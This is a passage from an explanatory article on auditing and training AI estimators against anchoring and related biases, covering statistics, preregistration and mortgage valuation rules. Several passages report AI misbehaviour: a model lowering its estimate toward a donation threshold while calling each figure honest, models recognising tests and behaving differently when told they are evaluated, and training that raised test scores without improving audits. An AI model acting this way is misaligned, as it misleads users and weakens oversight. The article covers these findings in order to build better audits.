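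### Training for the same answer with different anchors

Scoring rules reward accuracy in general, whereas consistency training could target anchoring directly. A developer would give the model the same question twice, once with "The slot machine stopped on 64" and once with 79 in place of 64, and penalise any difference between the answers, which wouldn't require knowing the right answer.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) applied a related method to differently worded versions of the same question, training the model toward the answer that most versions produced. This improved agreement and accuracy across 11 datasets, and some of the gain carried over to wordings and datasets not used in training. The experiment didn't test anchors. Earlier tests of a closely related approach had covered only flattery of the user and attempts to bypass safety rules, according to *Consistency Training Along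 the Transformer Stack* (2026), which adds other kinds of misleading context.

A model can be consistent but inaccurate, though, as it would be if it answered 50 to every question. If a model underestimates large portions of food however the question is worded, training it toward its majority answer will reinforce the error. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) names a similar danger in its title. Training would be safer if it penalized inconsistency and also rewarded accuracy on questions with known answers.

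### Changing the model's internal values

Activation steering changes a model's internal values while it is answering, without retraining it. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues gave models pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. They averaged the difference between the resulting internal values to get a direction **v**, and then subtracted a multiple of it from the values **h** at one layer:

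$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The multiplier α controls the strength of the change. At the best settings, steering reduced the measured judgement bias by about 28 per cent on average in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Llama's average score on 25 other benchmarks hardly changed, but Qwen's fell by 19 percentage points, which is a very large loss for a partial reduction in bias.

It is also unclear what the steering removed. Random directions worked nearly as well as learned ones, which reduced bias by only 1.6 per cent more. Directions learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another. Huang and colleagues conclude that the directions capture something broad about bias. Another possibility is that almost any strong disturbance makes a model respond less to cues in the prompt, whether misleading or useful.

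### A model that ignores useful numbers too

The main danger in training against anchoring is over-correction. A model that ignored every suggested number would score perfectly on questions where the number came from a slot machine, but it would also ignore a surveyor's valuation or a second laboratory test.

Atwell and colleagues' training experiment shows how a good score can hide a change of this kind in how a model uses evidence. They compared how far a user's opinion and a third party's opinion moved a model's estimates. Before training, the third party's opinion had almost no effect on Llama 3.2 1B, while the user's raised its log-odds by 1.16, enough to move an estimate from 50 to 76 per cent. They then fine-tuned the model on the answers it had given that were most consistent with Bayes' rule. Afterwards, the user's opinion had only slightly more influence than a third party's.

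Most of that change came from the third party's opinion rather than from a drop in flattery. The third party's opinion now moved an estimate of 50 per cent to 66, and the user's opinion still moved it to 68. When Atwell and colleagues sampled five estimates per question instead of one, the total effect of the user's opinion was larger after training than before. Their other method, which trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, reduced this effect in both tests.

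Removing one bias can also expose another. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 80 per cent, a conservative model estimates 65, and a user's opinion raises its answer to 75. Training the model not to defer to users would return its answer to 65 and increase its error from 5 points to 15. A developer who measured only the influence of the user's opinion would count this as a success.

Training could guard against over-correction by pairing informative and irrelevant anchors. In the earlier parcel example, for instance, the best estimate of the weight before any anchor is 120 grams. The prompt then adds a number, described either as random or as the reading from a second scale of the same quality.

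| Added number | Source given in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | Random-number generator | 120 |
| 80 | Random-number generator | 120 |
| 160 | Second scale | 133 |
| 80 | Second scale | 107 |

A model that ignores every added number gets only the top two rows right, and one that always moves its estimate a third of the way toward the added number gets only the bottom two. To get all four right, the model has to take into account where the number came from. The training set should also vary the accuracy of the second scale. If the scale's errors had a standard deviation of 10 grams instead of 20, a reading of 160 grams should raise the estimate to 147. A model that had only learned to move a third of the way whenever a prompt mentions a scale would get this case wrong.

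The experiments described here did not test this proposal. A model might learn to recognise phrases such as "random-number generator" without becoming better at judging an unreliable website or an intern's guess. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found a comparable problem when they tried to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

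Test cases should use quantities, sources and wordings that didn't appear in training. Developers would also need to repeat the tests after any further post-training. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* suggests that one fix might work for both high and low anchors in the same model, but that later training could undo it.

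## How can an estimator be audited for these biases?

An organisation can audit an estimator by changing one part of its input at a time and comparing the change in the estimate with the change the evidence justifies. It should test the complete system its staff use, including standing instructions, retrieval software and any later correction, because each can alter the bias.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and most models' estimates tended to fall on that side. When they included the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its chat app, the bias fell by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Auditing these two models without that prompt would therefore have overstated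 the bias in the app.

An audit needs to compare the model's answers, not just read its reasoning. In one case, an estimate below 40 million spots would have triggered the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and then 36 million, repeatedly describing its latest number as honest in its summarised reasoning.

### What to change and what to measure

| Distortion | What the auditor changes | Measure | Correct result |
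|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an irrelevant number | A high or low number with no bearing on the case | Anchoring index | 0 |
| Wrong weight on an informative number | The same numbers, from a source of known accuracy | Anchoring index | The weight that the source's accuracy justifies |
| Compression | One exactly known input, over a wide range | Elasticity | 1, if the answer should be proportional to the input |
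| Too much or too little shrinkage | Nothing (the auditor uses past cases with known outcomes) | Slope of truth on estimates | 1 |
| Base-rate neglect and conservatism | The base rate and the strength of the evidence, separately | Weights *a* and *b* | 1 for both |
| Wrong weight on a retrieved case | One retrieved case, removed or given a new value | Case weight | The weight that the case's relevance justifies |

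For prices, doses and other positive quantities, the auditor can use Jhang's logarithmic index:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate under high anchor} / \text{estimate under low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor} / \text{low anchor})}$$

The auditor should also run each case without an anchor, to see whether one of the two anchors pulls harder.

Elasticity has the same form, with the exact input in place of the anchor. Suppose the dose of a drug should be proportional to body weight, and a system recommends 300 mg for a 20 kg patient and 900 mg for an otherwise identical 80 kg patient. The elasticity is ln(3)/ln(4), or about 0.79, but proportional dosing requires 1, so the system fails. A real audit should use more than two weights, as Riccio and colleagues did.

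To check whether a system shrinks its estimates too much, the team can regress the true values on the estimates. This requires a sample of the cases that the system normally handles, and a slope above 1 indicates too much shrinkage. For yes-or-no forecasts, the team can instead fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts. A coefficient above 1 means that the forecasts are too close to 50 per cent. If the team publishes an average of ten forecasts, it should test the average.

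A hospital could estimate the two weights in Bayes' rule separately by writing nine versions of each patient record, combining base rates of 1, 10 and 30 per cent with test likelihood ratios of 3, 9 and 27. It would then regress the log-odds of the answers on the log-odds of the base rate and the log likelihood ratio, and the coefficients would be *a* and *b*. The intercept should be zero, and a positive one means that the answers are too high whatever the evidence.

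The case weight is the change in the estimate divided by the change in the retrieved case's value. If a lender raises the price of one comparable sale from $440,000 to $540,000 and the valuation rises by $20,000, the weight is 0.2, the same as in a plain average of five sales. A sale from the wrong city should have a weight of zero. The auditor has to hold the other retrieved cases fixed, since the software may otherwise replace a case that the auditor removes.

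### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose a lender wants to know whether an irrelevant number affects its home valuation system. The lender takes eight recently sold houses and tests each with a high and a low figure, adding one at a time to the house's file and clearly labelling it as belonging to an unrelated property. The high figure is 1.5 times the sale price and the low figure is the sale price divided by 1.5, so the denominator of the index is ln(2.25), or 0.811. The system values each house five times with each figure. The numbers below are invented.

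| House | Average estimate, low figure | Average estimate, high figure | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | $210,000 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| B | $310,000 | $310,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | $250,000 | $280,000 | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| D | $400,000 | $404,000 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| E | $180,000 | $207,000 | 1.15 | 0.17 |
| F | $500,000 | $490,000 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| G | $350,000 | $385,000 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
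| H | $240,000 | $252,000 | 1.05 | 0.06 |

Before the test, the lender set 0.10 as the highest index it would tolerate. At that level, valuations made with the high figure would be about 8 per cent above those made with the low one. The system passes only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the index lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

The mean index is 0.067 and the standard deviation across houses is 0.071. For eight houses, the interval is

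$$0.067 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{0.071}{\sqrt{8}}$$

or about 0.01 to 0.13. The system fails. Its true index may well be below 0.10, but the lender doesn't have enough evidence to rely on that.

The right index depends on the source of the number. If the same figures had come from a surveyor whose errors were as large as the system's own and unrelated to them, the right index would be 0.5, and an index of 0.067 would mean that the system was ignoring useful evidence.

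Bounding the size of the effect is more useful than testing whether it is zero, because a significance test can flag a trivial pull when there are many cases and miss a dangerous one when there are too few. Jhang set the smallest effect worth caring about for each hypothesis before collecting the main data. The 45 formal tests covered several biases. Eleven found a significant effect in the predicted direction, but only one of those effects was larger than the minimum.

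### More cases or more answers per case?

The number of cases needed depends on how much the index varies between them and on the margin, which is the distance between the limit and the index that the auditor expects. For an 80 per cent chance of passing a sound system, the approximate number is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times \text{standard deviation}}{\text{margin}}\right)^2$$

If the lender's true index is 0.07, the margin is 0.03 and the lender needs about 44 houses. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of houses needed. The lender should draw 44 new houses and judge the system on those alone, because adding houses until the interval fits would give a bad system repeated chances to pass.

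Asking for more answers about the same eight houses would help much less. Suppose the true index varies between houses with a variance of 0.0036, and random variation in the answers adds 0.0064 to the index from any one pair (one answer with each figure). These values are also invented, but they roughly match the spread in the table. With *n* houses and *k* pairs of answers per house,

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0036}{n} + \frac{0.0064}{nk}}$$

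| Houses | Pairs of answers per house | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.021 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.016 |

Asking about the same houses repeatedly averages out randomness in the answers but doesn't show how the system treats other houses. An auditor who analysed five pairs from each of eight houses as 40 independent cases would report a standard error of about 0.016 instead of the correct 0.025.

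Riccio and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating the food as the independent unit. To get an interval, they drew 168 foods at random from their set of 168, allowing repeats, and recalculated the elasticity. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the resulting 95 per cent intervals were between 0.02 and 0.07 wide. They also tested their analysis code before collecting the main data, a check any auditor can copy with little effort. Given artificial answers with a known elasticity of 0.70, the code returned 0.699.

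Estimating the slope of truth on estimates can take far more cases. If the correct slope is 1 and the estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, about 94 cases give a standard error of 0.05. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes 1,200.

Unusual cases need a separate sample because a random one will contain few of them. The auditor should select them by a feature known in advance, such as a house's floor area, or by the estimate itself. Selecting houses because they sold for high prices would make even the best possible estimator appear to undervalue them.

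### One question and 2,430 experiments

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* demonstrates how easily an auditor could get the desired answer. It crossed nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with five estimation questions and these choices:

- three standing instructions (a human-like persona, an incentive or none);
- three distances between the anchor and the answer;
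- three ways to deliver the anchor (in a comparison question, embedded in the text or mentioned incidentally);
- two rules for outliers (keep or drop).

Each of the 2,430 combinations is a defensible experiment. The anchoring indices ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. The paper puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore pick three models from different families that all anchored about as much as people do and present them as a robust finding, without mentioning the combinations that showed no anchoring.

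The spread probably exaggerates how much two careful audits would differ. Each index comes from a single question, so part of the variation is noise that averaging over 50 questions would remove. The two outlier rules also apply to the same answers, so there are only 1,215 distinct sets of conditions. The paper presents the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about how strongly models anchor.

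Selective reporting is a danger even with a strict pass mark. A system whose true index is exactly at the lender's limit of 0.10 has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one test by luck. If someone runs 20 independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 40 per cent. Each version may cost only a few dollars, and a manager who wants to launch the system has a reason to keep trying.

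Preregistration removes most of this freedom. Before the test, the auditor records the exact model version and settings, the full text of the prompts, the cases, the main measure, the pass mark, and the rules for refusals and unreadable answers. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* also covers the history of trial runs, because someone could otherwise search privately for a favourable test and then register it. An auditor who plans to try several wordings has to list them all and report every result.

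Preregistration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because it is then easy to try many designs and report only some. The paper attributes to Horton and colleagues the objection that preregistration has little benefit for such experiments. A better objection is that any single registered design is arbitrary. This matters less for an organisation than for a scientist, because the organisation wants to know about one system, whose model, instructions and settings are already fixed. It still has to choose the anchors and cases, but it can register several sets in advance and require the system to pass even on the set where it does worst.

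### Cases that the model has seen before

Classic test questions are a poor choice for an audit because a model may have read about the experiments they come from. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, list memorisation among the threats to studies that use models in place of people. They also cite a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model is free of a bias just because people don't have it.

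Recent cases from the organisation's own files, such as houses that sold last month or patients whose results arrived after the model's training ended, are safer because the model is less likely to know the answers already. Repeating the anchoring test with the same numbers from a reliable source, as Jhang did, can help identify any answers it does know. The auditor must check that the system's search tool can't find the outcomes, and should keep the cases private so that they don't enter later training data.

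### When the model changes without notice

A passing result applies only to the version tested, and a provider can change a model without changing its name. Jhang recorded the model names requested in each experiment but couldn't verify whether the providers had altered the service behind them. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid this problem by keeping the same parameter file.

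Other organisations can keep a small fixed set of cases and run it every week and after any change to the instructions or the retrieval database. Comparing each case with its own earlier results removes the differences between cases, so even 20 cases can reveal a large change, though not a small one. If the results change, they should repeat the full audit with new cases. They should also save all inputs and outputs, since they may not be able to run the old version again.

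### When the model recognises the test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

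Test recognition matters for an audit only if it changes the estimates. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models detect tests, warns that recognition could make a measured property look better or worse than it is. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

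Betley and colleagues have the most relevant evidence, because they measured bias in numerical estimates. Telling the models that the giraffe question and others like it were part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. It fell almost to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. That bias came from the models' preferences between outcomes, so anchoring may not respond the same way. Bose found that naming the experiment barely changed the anchoring index for gpt-oss-120b.

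An auditor can measure how recognising a test affects a system's bias by stating in a random half of the cases that they are a test. If the measured bias is lower in those cases, the system may also be doing better than usual on unlabelled cases that it recognises as tests. If there is no difference, recognition is less of a concern.

The other half should look like ordinary work, arriving through the usual software and mixed with real requests whose answers staff will check before anyone acts on them. A random-number generator would look out of place in a mortgage file and could reveal the test. A clearly labelled price from an unrelated property is just as irrelevant and much less conspicuous.

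### A legal duty to test property valuations

US law already requires some lenders to test automated estimates. *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, a rule from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and five other agencies, covers mortgage lenders and companies that issue securities backed by mortgages. It took effect on 1 October 2025, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Mortgage Originators And Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). Lenders must have policies and controls designed to:

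- make the estimates reliable enough to justify a high level of confidence;
- prevent people from manipulating the data;
- avoid conflicts of interest where possible;
- require tests and reviews of random samples;
- comply with laws against discrimination.

The underlying statute covers "any computerized model" that lenders or issuers use to value a consumer's main home as security for a mortgage. That wording seems broad enough to include a language model. But the rule applies only to values used in credit decisions or certain decisions about securities, so a bank can use a model to monitor its existing loans without meeting these standards.

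The agencies left the design of the tests to each institution, so a lender could comply without detecting the errors described here. Suppose 2 per cent of homes are unusually large and a system undervalues them by 30 per cent. A random sample of 200 would contain about four such homes, and they would add only 0.6 percentage points to the average error. The lender could use the same sample to regress sale prices on estimates, but the rule doesn't require it.

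Random sampling could even reward anchoring. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $440,000 for a house that the other evidence values at $400,000. A system that is given the agreed price and moves halfway toward it will estimate $420,000. When the sale goes through at $440,000, the anchored estimate is off by 4.5 per cent and an independent one would have been off by 9, so the anchored system looks more accurate. But the lender wanted the valuation to find out whether the buyer was paying too much. To detect the anchoring, the lender has to run the system on the same house with the agreed price hidden, and again with a different price in the file.

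A lender might have reason to run that test under the standard on manipulation of data, for example if its loan officers could raise a valuation by entering an optimistic figure. A lender that buys its valuations from another company may need that company's help to change the inputs. Some commenters asked the agencies to regulate the developers instead, and several recommended an independent testing body. The agencies kept the responsibility with lenders and issuers but allowed them to hire outside testers.
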